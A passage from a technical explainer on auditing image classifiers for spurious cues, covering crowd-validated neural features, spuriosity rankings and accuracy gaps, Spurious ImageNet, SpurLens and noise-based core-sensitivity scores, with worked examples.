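Workers label a feature after looking at only five images, but the scores use many more. Singla and Feizi tested whether the label also holds for the additional images. For each of the 160 spurious pairs, they took the 65 training images in the class that activated the feature most (about 5% of the class) and showed workers the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 pairs (95%), most workers answered that the heatmaps focused on the same visual attribute.

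Singla and colleagues made the test harder by using the top 260 images, about 20% of a class, and showing 15 of them in three panels. Workers had to judge the heatmaps consistent both within each panel and across panels. The maps passed for 4,763 of the 5,000 pairs, or 95.26%. The rate was 96.48% for core features but only 86.83% (547 of 630) for spurious ones, which are the features a reliance score uses. The overall rate is high mainly because seven out of eight pairs are core.

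Wang and colleagues ranked images in all 357 classes, so they seem to have kept the 83 spurious pairs that failed. The test also covers only the images with high activations. A spuriosity gap depends equally on the images at the bottom of the ranking, where the cue is supposed to be absent, and for those they offer example pictures but no crowd study. The pictures look convincing, but they cover only a handful of the 357 classes.

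### Reusing the surrogate on new data

Adversarial training takes the most compute of any step, and it works poorly on small datasets. Wang and colleagues skip it by freezing every layer of the ImageNet surrogate except the last and training a new final linear layer on the new dataset, which takes minutes. The new layer supplies the weights in the importance formula, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

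On Waterbirds this found units that focus entirely on the background, and the lowest-ranked waterbird images for those units showed birds on land. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond from brown hair. Some units responded to faces instead of hair, and the people in the highest-ranked images appeared to be of one race and those in the lowest-ranked images of another. Researchers had used CelebA to study a spurious link between hair colour and gender, and Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to report one between hair colour and race.

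They also tried UTKFace, a set of face pictures not designed to contain spurious cues. Looking at 15 units per class, they found a suit and tie as a cue for the class male, the colour pink for female and glasses for Indian.

The shortcut can only find cues that the ImageNet units already respond to. The new classifiers reached 95.3% accuracy on CelebA and 86.5% on gender in UTKFace, but 66.7% on race, which has five classes. When accuracy is low, the frozen units may lack information that a classifier trained on the new data would use, and the audit would miss any cue that depends on it. Wang and colleagues did not test the shortcut on tissue slides or satellite images, which, unlike the Waterbirds photographs, do not resemble ImageNet's.

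### Principal components for each class

Neuhaus and colleagues start from the same quantities but look at how they vary. For an image x and class k, they multiply each unit's activation by its weight for the class, which gives a list of 2,048 contributions, ψ(x). Singla and Feizi rank units by the class average of these contributions. Neuhaus and colleagues subtract the average and apply principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each direction v is a weighted combination of units, and all of them are at right angles to one another. The contribution of a component to the class's score is

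α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) × (projection of ψ(x) − average ψ onto v)

and the class's score is the sum of all the α values plus a constant.

In the earlier example, the importance ranking puts the first unit on top, but the principal components capture only the second. The first unit adds 0.5 to the score on every image, so it has no variation for a component to capture. The second adds 2 on 15% of images and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.3. It forms a component with α = 1.7 where the cue is present and −0.3 where it is absent. Adding the constant, 0.8, returns the original scores of 2.5 and 0.5.

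Hummingbirds are a real example. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of their training photographs, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues computed the components on Singla and Feizi's surrogate, and the feeder appeared among the top five. The top five single units all showed similar groups of images, and none of them picked out the feeder. Ranking units by importance can select near-duplicates, whereas components at right angles tend to pick out different groups.

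The method misses any cue that appears equally strongly in every image of a class. Because the cue doesn't vary within the class, its contribution ends up in the constant and no component represents it.

Neuhaus and colleagues also set a stricter standard, looking for *harmful* spurious features, where the cue alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, they start from a plain grey image and alter it to maximise α. They keep the ten components whose generated images the surrogate most confidently assigns to the class. A machine-learning researcher then marks a component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the object, the five photographs that activate it most consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps fall mostly off the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours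 for ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

They tested the spurious features they had found on real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Four classifiers, three of them without adversarial training, labelled pictures of bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds. They used such pictures to build a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 classes. The earlier procedure had reported no spurious feature in 46 of those classes, including hummingbird (bird feeders), koala (eucalyptus leaves) and freight car (graffiti).

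The figure of 46 understates the older method's performance. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from those where their own method had found spurious features, used a different surrogate and inspected ten components instead of five units. The older method reported spurious features in 357 classes against their 233, so it reported them in at least 124 classes where they found none. Part of that difference comes from their stricter standard. Each method finds cues that the other misses, so an auditor who wants wide coverage would do best to run both.

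### Cues that escape the procedure

Heatmaps work only for cues that occupy a particular region of the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues such as gender and race. The CelebA result is a partial exception, but the heatmap marked only the face, and the researchers had to infer race by comparing the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures. The object's size and position are even harder to identify this way. *Corner Cases* (2025) shows that ImageNet favours large, centred objects. A worker who sees the highlight on a large, centred bird will answer "main object", even if the unit responds partly to the bird's size.

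People may also fail to recognise a cue they aren't expecting. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, and asked 200 people to judge from explanations whether a network was fit to deploy. Participants who had not been told about possible spurious signals did not detect the reliance with any explanation method. Those who had been told detected it with only one method, and only when the signal was visible. In a separate computational test, some heatmap methods also pointed to a spurious signal in networks that did not use it. The study did not test the neural activation maps that Singla and Feizi use, and their Mechanical Turk workers had the easier task of judging whether a highlighted region is on the object. Even so,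 a blurred background would probably be as hard to spot in their pictures.

The audited classifier may also use cues that the surrogate ignores. Wang and colleagues consider this a small risk. They argue that the training data determine which patterns predict a class, that different classifiers tend to have large accuracy gaps in the same classes, and that most of what an adversarially trained network ignores is meaningless to people. They add that adversarially trained networks rely on spurious cues more than ordinary networks do, so they should reveal more of these cues. The argument is weaker when the audited classifier and the surrogate were trained on different data. *SpurLens* (2025) asked GPT-4 for 32 candidate cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes and tested five multimodal language models on them. For the tench, a fish, the cue with the largest effect was a net, a dock, reeds or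 a fishing rod, depending on the model.

Newer tools describe cues in words instead of using a fixed set of units. *SPELUNKA* (2026) recovered *water*, *ocean*, *trees* and *forest* from Waterbirds images without labels for birds or backgrounds. *S²COPE* (2026) generated phrases such as "orange circular marker" for skin-lesion photographs, where coloured patches accompany benign lesions. Filtering on these phrases found the images with patches at 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall, although choosing which phrases to filter on still required patch labels. Both tools search the data, so a particular classifier may not use the candidate cues they find.

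*UNBOX* (2026) searches the audited classifier instead, without access to its training data or internal activations. It generates images that the classifier labels with high confidence and collects words that describe them. For the class baseball player, the words were mostly about outdoor sports in general and less about baseball. Its evidence for spurious cues consists of selected examples, so it has no equivalent yet of the 86.83% validation rate for Singla and colleagues' spurious features.

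## Ranking images by spurious cues and measuring the accuracy gap

After crowd workers have labelled each class's units as core or spurious, the spurious units can be used to rank the class's images. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues compare the audited classifier's accuracy at the two ends of each class's ranking. The difference, called the *spurious gap*, depends on only 20 images per class.

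### From activations to a gap

Some units respond strongly to almost everything and others only weakly, so a plain average of activations would mostly reflect the strong ones. Moayeri and colleagues therefore standardise each activation within the class. The *spuriosity* of an image is

spuriosity = average, over the class's spurious units, of (activation on this image − mean activation) / standard deviation

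where the mean and standard deviation come from images of the same class.

Suppose the class otter has two spurious units, one for water (mean 0.9, standard deviation 0.4) and one for rocks (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.2). A picture of an otter in a lake has activations of 1.5 and 0.4. The standardised values are (1.5 − 0.9)/0.4 = 1.5 and (0.4 − 0.5)/0.2 = −0.5, and the spuriosity is their mean, 0.5. A picture of an otter on a lawn has activations of 0.1 and 0.3, which standardise to −2 and −1, so its spuriosity is −1.5.

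ImageNet's validation set, which classifiers don't see in training, has 50 images per class. Moayeri and colleagues rank them by spuriosity and test the audited classifier on the ten highest and the ten lowest:

spurious gap = accuracy on the top ten − accuracy on the bottom ten

If the classifier correctly labels 9 of the 10 top-ranked otter images and 6 of the 10 bottom-ranked ones, the gap is 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points.

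Standardising within the class makes an image's spuriosity relative to the other images in that class. If nearly every otter photograph shows water, even the bottom ten may show some, and the gap will understate how much accuracy the classifier loses on otters without water. Averaging over units can also hide a strong cue, since a picture with a lot of water and no rocks can rank among the middle 30 images, which are left out of the gap.

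### How much of a gap is luck

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 10 images, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 14 points. The gap is the difference between two such accuracies, so its standard error is about 20 points. In the otter example, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, the gap's standard error is 18 points and its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 66 points. Because this interval includes zero, a developer can't tell whether the classifier relies on water at all.

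Errors in different classes are unrelated, so averaging over classes removes most of the noise.

| Classes averaged | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points |
| 10 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 2.9 points |
| 357 | 1.1 points |

The accuracy gap averaged over all 357 classes with a spurious feature is precise enough to compare classifiers, but the gap for one class and one classifier isn't. Even for a deployment that uses ten of the classes, the average gap has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Testing more classifiers doesn't fix the imprecision for a single class, because they are all tested on the same 20 images.

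### Results for 89 classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues computed the average gap for 89 ImageNet classifiers. Even the best classifiers were less accurate on low-spuriosity images than on high-spuriosity images, and the gaps ranged from 10 to 30 points. The standard error was about one point, so most of the difference between a gap of 10 and a gap of 30 is real.

The accuracy gap may still add little information beyond accuracy itself. Across the 89 classifiers, accuracy on low-spuriosity images follows a strong linear trend with accuracy on high-spuriosity images, much like accuracy on the line. Suppose that moving from the top to the bottom of the ranking lowers every model's accuracy by 0.8 on the probit scale. A model with 95% accuracy at the top then has 80% at the bottom, and a model with 80% at the top has 52%. Their gaps are 15 and 28 points, but both models lie on the same line, and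 ranking them by gap gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. To add information, a reliance score should use a model's distance from the line instead of the raw gap.

Two kinds of model did depart from the trend. Zero-shot CLIP models were above it, so they lost less accuracy than others when the cue was weak. CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions, and in zero-shot use it picks the class whose name fits the picture best, with no training on ImageNet labels. Adversarially trained models were below the trend and lost more. (The introduction to the paper words the CLIP result the other way round, but the results section and its plot support this version.)

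The choice of surrogate could exaggerate both departures. The surrogate is adversarially trained on ImageNet, so its units probably match the cues that other adversarially trained ImageNet models use. CLIP was trained on different images and may depend on cues that no unit of the surrogate tracks. If so, the bottom ten images would still contain some of CLIP's cues, and its gap would look small. A noise test puts CLIP on the opposite side, which is another reason to treat its small gap as tentative.

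### Classes differ more than models do

Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy gaps class by class and found an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The gaps varied 3.1 times as much across classes as across models. If one classifier has a large gap for some class, others probably do too.

Some of this pattern comes from the design of the test. A blurry otter image in the bottom ten lowers accuracy for most classifiers and so widens their otter gaps. Sampling error of this kind increases the differences between classes and the correlation between models, but hardly affects the differences between models, so the true ratio is probably lower than 3.1.

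Still, class differences are useful to anyone who has to forecast accuracy for one classifier. A single-class gap for that classifier is too noisy, but the same class's average gap over many other classifiers can stand in for most of it. A simple estimate is

gap for this model and class ≈ model's average gap + class's average gap − overall average gap

For example, suppose a model's gap averages 15 points over all classes, and a class's gap averages 35 points over all models. If the overall average is 20, the estimated gap for that model on that class is 15 + 35 − 20 = 30 points. The model's average is precise, but the class's average still has error from its 20 images, so it helps to have more images of the classes that matter.

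Knowing which classes will lose accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between models. If a shift removes the cue from a few sensitive classes, most classifiers will lose accuracy on them, so the choice depends on the smaller differences between models. A developer who can't change the training data would do better to use class gaps to decide which classes to collect more pictures for.

Class gaps may transfer less well between less similar models. In *SpurLens*, simple linear classifiers trained on the image features inside the multimodal language model Qwen2-VL had an average gap similar to the full model's, but the correlation between their per-class gaps was only 0.25 (0.48 by rank). Both correlations are rough because the test covered just 15 classes.

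### When the cue lowers accuracy

The gap is negative in 15.7% of the classes (about 56 of 357), meaning accuracy is higher when the cue is weak. The most extreme case is car wheel, where accuracy is 54.2 points higher on the low-spuriosity images.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this by *feature collision*, in which a class's spurious cue is a core feature of another class. Suppose a unit responds to the body of a car, and the final layer gives it a weight of 0.3 for car wheel and 0.8 for sports car. If the activation rises from 1 to 3, the car wheel score goes up by 0.6 and the sports car score by 1.6. The cue raises the car wheel score but makes the classifier less likely to choose car wheel. Some of these errors are debatable, because a photograph of a wheel that shows most of a sports car contains both objects, and ImageNet allows only one label per image.

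Chance could produce many of the negative gaps. If every class had a true gap of 15 points, a single classifier would show a negative gap in about one class in six, close to the reported 15.7%. A deficit of 54 points is far too large to be due to chance. For smaller negative gaps, a useful check is whether the cue is a core feature of a class that the classifier often predicts by mistake.

When the cue becomes rarer, accuracy should fall in classes with a positive gap and rise in classes with a truly negative one. Averaging the gaps across both kinds of class understates the loss in the positive-gap classes, so a forecast for a particular mix of classes should weight each class's gap by its share of that mix.

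### The cue without the object

The spurious gap measures how well a classifier recognises an object when its usual cue is weak. Every image it uses contains the object, so it doesn't measure whether a classifier wrongly predicts the object when only the cue is present. Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a test set of real photographs, to measure that error.

To build the dataset, researchers sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by how strongly each spurious component responded to them. They kept an image only if at least two of four classifiers assigned it to the component's class and two people agreed that it showed the spurious cue but no object of that class.

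For each class, the score compares ordinary validation images of the class with images that contain only the spurious cue. The classifier assigns each image a probability for the class, and the score is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen image with the object gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen image with only the cue. An AUC of 1 means the classifier always ranks the real object higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers' own adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.246 for band-aid, so an image with only the cue outranked a real band-aid about three times out of four.

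The table shows ImageNet accuracy and the AUC averaged over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi's surrogate | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
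| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |

More accurate classifiers tend to have a higher AUC, but ResNet-101 is more accurate than ResNet-50 and does much worse on Spurious ImageNet. The AUC therefore measures something that accuracy doesn't. Training on ImageNet-21k helps, probably because it has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flag, bird feeder and eucalyptus. Even then, after fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet, the AUC can be as low as 0.5 for a few classes, such as flagpole and bakery.

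A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel images, because the AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a classifier gives every real quill a quill probability of 0.95 and every page of handwriting 0.90, the AUC is 1, but the classifier still labels every page a quill. A ConvNeXt-L first trained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for quill but labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures as quills. For puck, its AUC was 0.69 and it labelled every cue-only picture as a puck. The puck is tiny or out of sight in the validation images, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier never learned the object.

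The selection of images also affects comparisons between models. An image entered the set only if two of four classifiers made the mistake on it, so the set is harder for those four than for a similar model that wasn't used in the selection. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, has a mean AUC of 0.802, and the larger ConvNeXt-L has 0.803. The effect may be small for this pair, since models from the same family probably share mistakes.

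The AUC is also hard to convert into accuracy. A bird feeder with no bird has no correct ImageNet label, so the classifier's answer on it can't count towards accuracy. Relying on the cue lowers accuracy only when the classifier mislabels a picture that contains the cue but belongs to another class. Neuhaus and colleagues give the examples of a bee on a feeder classified as a hummingbird and a fountain classified as a fireboat because of its water jet. The loss in accuracy depends on how often such pictures appear in the new setting.

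### Rankings without a surrogate's features

Ranking images by the surrogate's units covers only 357 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *SpurLens* gets its candidate cues from GPT-4 and replaces the units with an object detector that can search for anything named in words. It audits multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures.

*SpurLens* first uses a series of questions to GPT-4 to remove candidate cues that are part of the object or hard to see in a picture. The detector then looks for each remaining cue in pictures that contain the object. A picture's score is the detector's highest confidence for that cue, or 0 if it finds nothing. *SpurLens* shows the model the K highest- and K lowest-scoring pictures, with K set to 50 or 100, and asks three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present. The gap is the difference in the share of "yes"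 answers between the two groups. *SpurLens* reports the cue with the largest gap for each class.

People agreed with the detector about 93% of the time on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and about 90% on ImageNet. For 20 pairs of object and cue, gaps based on people's labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the automatic ones. The gaps shrank as K grew, since a larger K brings in less extreme images, and levelled off at about K = 60. The ten-image gaps on ImageNet would probably also be smaller with more images from each end.

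Choosing the largest of up to 32 noisy gaps inflates the result even if no cue has any effect. As a check, the researchers ranked the images at random 16 times, took the largest gap, and averaged it over 16 repetitions. The table compares the average gaps, in percentage points, on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong spurious cues. The middle column uses the older ranking, which is based on neural features.

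| Model | SpurLens cue | Neural-feature ranking | Largest of 16 random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 |

For Qwen2-VL, nearly the whole gap could be due to chance. The largest of 32 random gaps is typically about 17% higher than the largest of 16, so if most candidates survived the filters, the random gap would rise to about 6.2 and exceed the measured one. The other three models have gaps well above the random level, as does Qwen2-VL on COCO, at 15.2 points against 8.7. The neural-feature ranking doesn't select the largest gap from several candidates, so its gaps aren't directly comparable with the random column.

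*SpurLens* warns that its results can't be used to compare models directly, because each model is evaluated on its own worst cue. A forecast across models would need the same list of cues for every model.

The accuracy gap for one cue can be used to forecast overall accuracy, which is the average of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the pictures. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse, a gap of 13 points. If 10% of the pictures lack a street, its overall accuracy is 96 − 0.1 × 13 = 94.7%. If a new setting raises that share to 60%, accuracy falls to 88.2%. The calculation treats a picture as either having the cue or not, but the gap was measured on the clearest cases of each, so the loss will usually be smaller for pictures in between.

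The same procedure works on pictures without the object, where "yes" is wrong. On the 100 ImageNet classes of Spurious ImageNet, the five models reported absent objects 10 to 26 times as often when the cue was present. Qwen2-VL reported them in 12.1% of the pictures with the cue and 0.5% of those without it. All five models are small, so larger ones may do better.

The researchers also tested some of the models on Waterbirds, which none of them had been trained to classify. Qwen2-VL correctly identified 96.0% of landbirds on land as not waterbirds, but only 64.0% of landbirds on water. LLaVA identified 59.3% of waterbirds on water and 13.2% of waterbirds on land. The worst group differs between the two models, and the odd look of birds pasted onto backgrounds may account for some of the errors.

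Two other methods rank images without human input or a surrogate model's units. *Spuriosity Rankings for Free* (2023) sorts images by how confidently an object detector finds the target object, and treats those with the highest scores as free of spurious cues. But the score measures how visible the object is, so a large, clear otter in a lake scores high despite the water. An accuracy gap based on this ranking would therefore mix the effect of the cue with that of a small or hidden object. *Sebra* (2025) ranks images of a class by the order in which a network learns them, on the theory that it learns those with strong spurious cues first. This works when the cue is easier to learn than the object, but if the object is easier, the order would reflect something else.

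### Training the final layer on low-spuriosity images

A ranking can also help reduce the gap. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer, using low-spuriosity images. The average gap fell below 5 points, and accuracy on the ordinary validation set dropped by 1 to 3 points. Evidently, the penultimate layer already carried enough information about the objects, and the old final layer gave too much weight to the cues.

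Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the share of new images that have the cue. Suppose a classifier has 85% accuracy with the cue and 65% without it, and tuning changes these to 80% and 75%. If 80% of the original images have the cue, overall accuracy falls from 81% to 79%. If only 30% of the new images have it, accuracy rises from 71% to 76.5%. In this example, the tuned classifier is more accurate overall whenever fewer than two-thirds of the images have the cue.

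Tuning makes the gap a less informative forecast, because the same ranking selects the training images and defines the test. The new layer learns not to rely on the listed cues, but an unlisted cue can still influence it while the gap looks small. Neuhaus and colleagues had a similar problem with their own repair, SpuFix, which needs no retraining and cancels a spurious component's contribution to the class score whenever that contribution is positive. On their adversarially trained ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The improvement on ordinary classifiers was smaller, from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L.

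SpuFix and the image selection for Spurious ImageNet depend on the same components, so part of SpuFix's gain could come from that overlap. A separate test therefore used 30 more pictures, ten each for hummingbird, gondola and flagpole, collected by hand without consulting any model. The original network assigned the wrong class suggested by the cue to 21 of them, and the repaired network did so for 7. The sample is small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

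An early version of Moayeri and colleagues' paper reports an external test of their tuned classifiers, in which the new layers improved effective robustness on ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and places), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. Higher effective robustness doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on the shifted images. On the ImageNet-V2 line fitted by Baek and colleagues, a drop in in-distribution accuracy from 76% to 74% lowers the expected shifted accuracy from 64.0% to 61.8%. A tuned model that scored 63% would have gained 1.2 points of effective robustness and lost a point of shifted accuracy. The test also measured only the effect of the tuning, so it doesn't show whether an untuned classifier's accuracy gap would have forecast its accuracy on those three datasets.

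## Adding noise to core and spurious regions

A spuriosity ranking compares different pictures of a class, so its accuracy gap can partly reflect other differences between them, such as blur. A noise test instead uses the same pictures twice, adding random noise once to only the core region and once to only the rest, and compares how much accuracy the classifier loses each time. If noise on the water lowers accuracy more than noise on the bird, the classifier probably relies on water. The test needs the classifier's outputs and a mask of the core region, but no pictures without the spurious cue.

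### Noise through a soft mask

Singla and Feizi use the surrogate's neural activation maps, whose values run from 0 to 1, as masks. They draw a random number for each pixel from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and compute

noisy pixel = original pixel + σ × mask value × random number

The noise strength σ is usually 0.25 for pixel values from 0 to 1, which leaves the picture recognisable to people. A pixel typically changes by about 0.25 at the centre of the highlighted region, where the mask value is 1, and by about 0.05 at the edge, where the mask value might be 0.2.

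Painting the region black is simpler than adding noise, but ImageNet classifiers didn't train on pictures with black patches, so the patch itself could lower accuracy. Noise also leaves the content visible, so a rough mask that spills onto the object doesn't erase it.

For each feature of a class, Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on the 65 training images from that class that activated the feature most. On drakes (male ducks), its accuracy without noise was 95.4%. Adding noise to any of the spurious features, such as water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points (27 of the 65 images). Adding noise to any of the core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points (3 images). The drop is probably smaller on an average drake image, because the test used the images in which each feature was strongest.

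In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This count uses the pair of features with the largest difference in each class, and an accuracy measured on 65 images has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance could explain a few of the 34 classes, but not most.

Classifiers also depend on different cues. Singla and colleagues report how much accuracy four classifiers lose when noise covers a single spurious feature. Four of their examples are below, in percentage points.

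| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle | 73.8 | 35.4 | 53.8 | 30.8 |
| Mountain tent | 47.7 | 10.8 | 75.4 | 20.0 |
| Police van | 44.6 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 13.8 |
| Bee | 40.0 | 15.4 | 36.9 | 3.1 |

CLIP loses the most of the four models on mountain tent and the least on police van. A single reliance score averages over such differences, so it may forecast accuracy poorly if a shift removes only a few cues.

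### Core and spurious accuracy, first version

Singla and Feizi compute two accuracies for each classifier. For each class, they merge the masks of its spurious features by taking the largest value at each pixel, and do the same for its core features. Core accuracy is accuracy with noise added to the area under the spurious mask, so the classifier has to depend on the core features. Spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise added to the area under the core mask. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

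They found that four ordinary classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions, at every noise strength. They concluded that the classifiers did not distinguish between the two kinds of region, but the experiment's design makes this conclusion hard to judge.

The main problem is that core accuracy and spurious accuracy are measured on different images. An image has a mask for a feature only if it is among the 65 that activate the feature most, so core accuracy uses images with strong spurious cues and spurious accuracy uses images with strong core cues. If a classifier is 95% accurate on the first set and 85% on the second, and noise doesn't affect it, its core accuracy will be 10 points higher than its spurious accuracy for reasons unrelated to reliance. After Singla and colleagues extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes, core accuracy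 would have covered 357 classes and spurious accuracy 985.

The core and spurious masks can also overlap. If the spurious mask for a bird on a branch covers part of the bird, noise added there also corrupts the bird and lowers core accuracy. Spurious masks are also less reliable than core masks, as the crowd workers' validation showed.

### The revised version

Singla and colleagues compute both accuracies on the same images and drop the spurious masks. They keep every image with at least one core mask and treat everything outside that mask as the spurious region, so the two masks add up to 1 at every pixel.

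Core masks often miss part of the object, so the first step is to enlarge them by *dilation*, which replaces each pixel's mask value with the largest value in a small square around it. Dilation is applied 15 times with a 5 × 5 square. Each pass extends the mask by 2 pixels in every direction, for a total of 30 pixels on each side in an image 224 pixels wide.

Using a surrogate model to define the core masks lets the test cover 985 classes and include cues that no one labelled, but it changes what the score measures. If the surrogate's top five units for a bird respond to its head and wings, the tail may fall outside the core mask, and a classifier that uses the tail then looks as if it relies on a spurious cue. Conversely, a spurious cue within 30 pixels of the object counts as core. Fingers around a band-aid, for example, would often be counted this way.

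The margin matters most for small objects. If a mask exactly covers a 56-pixel square object, dilation turns it into a 116-pixel square with 4.3 times the area, so more than three-quarters of the "core" region is background.

### Relative foreground and core sensitivity

A classifier that is robust to noise loses little accuracy wherever the noise is added, so its core and spurious accuracy are close whether or not it relies on the background. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* corrects for this by dividing the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible for a classifier with the same average accuracy under noise.

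Write C for core accuracy, S for spurious accuracy and m for their mean. C lies as far above m as S lies below it, so the gap C − S equals both 2(C − m) and 2(m − S). C can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most 2(1 − m). S can't fall below 0, so the gap is also at most 2m. The smaller limit applies, and

score = (C − S) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means noise in either region lowers accuracy by the same amount. It is called *relative foreground sensitivity* (RFS) when people draw the object and background masks. Singla and colleagues use the same formula with their dilated core masks and call the result *relative core sensitivity* (RCS).

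On a plot with spurious accuracy on the horizontal axis and core accuracy on the vertical axis, the score is a classifier's distance above the diagonal divided by the greatest possible distance for the same m.

For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, Singla and colleagues report a core accuracy of 52.0% and a spurious accuracy of 12.1%. The gap is 0.399 and the mean is 0.321. The largest possible gap for that mean is 0.641, so the RCS is 0.399 / 0.641 = 0.62.

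The same gap can produce very different scores.

| Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Largest possible gap | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| 55% | 45% | 100 points | 0.10 |
| 90% | 80% | 30 points | 0.33 |

When m is below 50%, the formula reduces to the difference between the accuracies divided by their sum. When m is above 50%, it reduces to the difference between the error rates divided by their sum. The last row has error rates of 10% and 20%, so the score is 10/30. Any classifier whose error rate doubles when the noise moves to the core region gets the same score if m is above 50%.

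Normalising the gap can reverse the ranking of two models. Inception-V4 has a core accuracy of 81.9% and a spurious accuracy of 67.7%, a gap of 14.2 points. EfficientNet-B4 has 91.2% and 82.3%, a gap of 8.8 points. By the raw gap, Inception-V4 relies more on core features, but its RCS is lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.33 for EfficientNet-B4.

### Results on RIVAL10

The RFS results come from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Workers outlined the object in each photograph. The researchers froze each network and trained a new final layer on the ten classes, and every network exceeded 90% accuracy. They tested seven noise levels, from σ = 0.12 to σ = 0.82, drawing random noise ten times per level for each of about 5,000 test images.

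ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, a ResNet trained without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, had the second lowest. The low score for adversarial training agrees with the spuriosity rankings.

The RFS of transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, rose with the noise level, while that of ResNets stayed roughly constant. The study's interpretation is that transformers shift their reliance towards the object as image quality drops.

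Object class also had a large effect. Across networks of similar size, predictions for ships and birds were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also found differences between classes when it tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with altered backgrounds. The classes that lost the most accuracy were usually the same for all versions, although one class lost 80% with one version and 20% with another.

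### Results for 42 ImageNet classifiers

RIVAL10 has few classes, and a new final layer changes the weight of each feature in a network. Singla and colleagues avoid both limitations by testing 42 ImageNet classifiers with their original final layers on 226,946 images. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks, such as ResNets, and 0.23 for transformers. Zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest values, 0.12 and 0.14.

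They also compare EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, which differ by only 0.37 points in accuracy without noise (*clean accuracy*) but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. They conclude that clean accuracy isn't enough to describe a classifier. But the difference in core accuracy reflects both reliance on spurious features and resistance to noise, since EfficientNet-B4's spurious accuracy is also 14.6 points higher. EfficientNet-B4's core accuracy is 4 points above its own clean accuracy, so noise outside the core region helped it, perhaps by hiding other objects.

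The clean accuracies also differ from the usual in-distribution accuracy, which is measured on held-out images. The test images come from ImageNet's training set, so all the classifiers except the CLIP models had trained on them. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained at the same strength as the surrogate scores 82.0% on these images, while the surrogate scores 57.9% on ImageNet. For forecasting, it would be better to compute RCS on held-out images, for which the surrogate can also produce masks.

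### Clean errors in the normaliser

RCS counts every error, including those a classifier makes without any noise. These errors occur in both conditions, so they cancel in the numerator but enlarge the denominator. Suppose a classifier has a 4% clean error rate, and noise on the object always causes three times as many new errors as noise on the background. Weak noise might add 3 and 1 points, giving error rates of 7% and 5% and a score of 2/12 = 0.17. Strong noise might add 30 and 10 points, giving error rates of 34% and 14% and a score of 20/48 = 0.42. The score more than doubles although the classifier's relative sensitivity to the two regions hasn't changed.

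This could explain part of the rise in transformers' RFS. They resist noise well, so at low noise levels most of their errors are clean errors, which pull the score towards zero. The same effect could lower their RCS at σ = 0.25.

One way to check is to divide by the total accuracy lost to noise:

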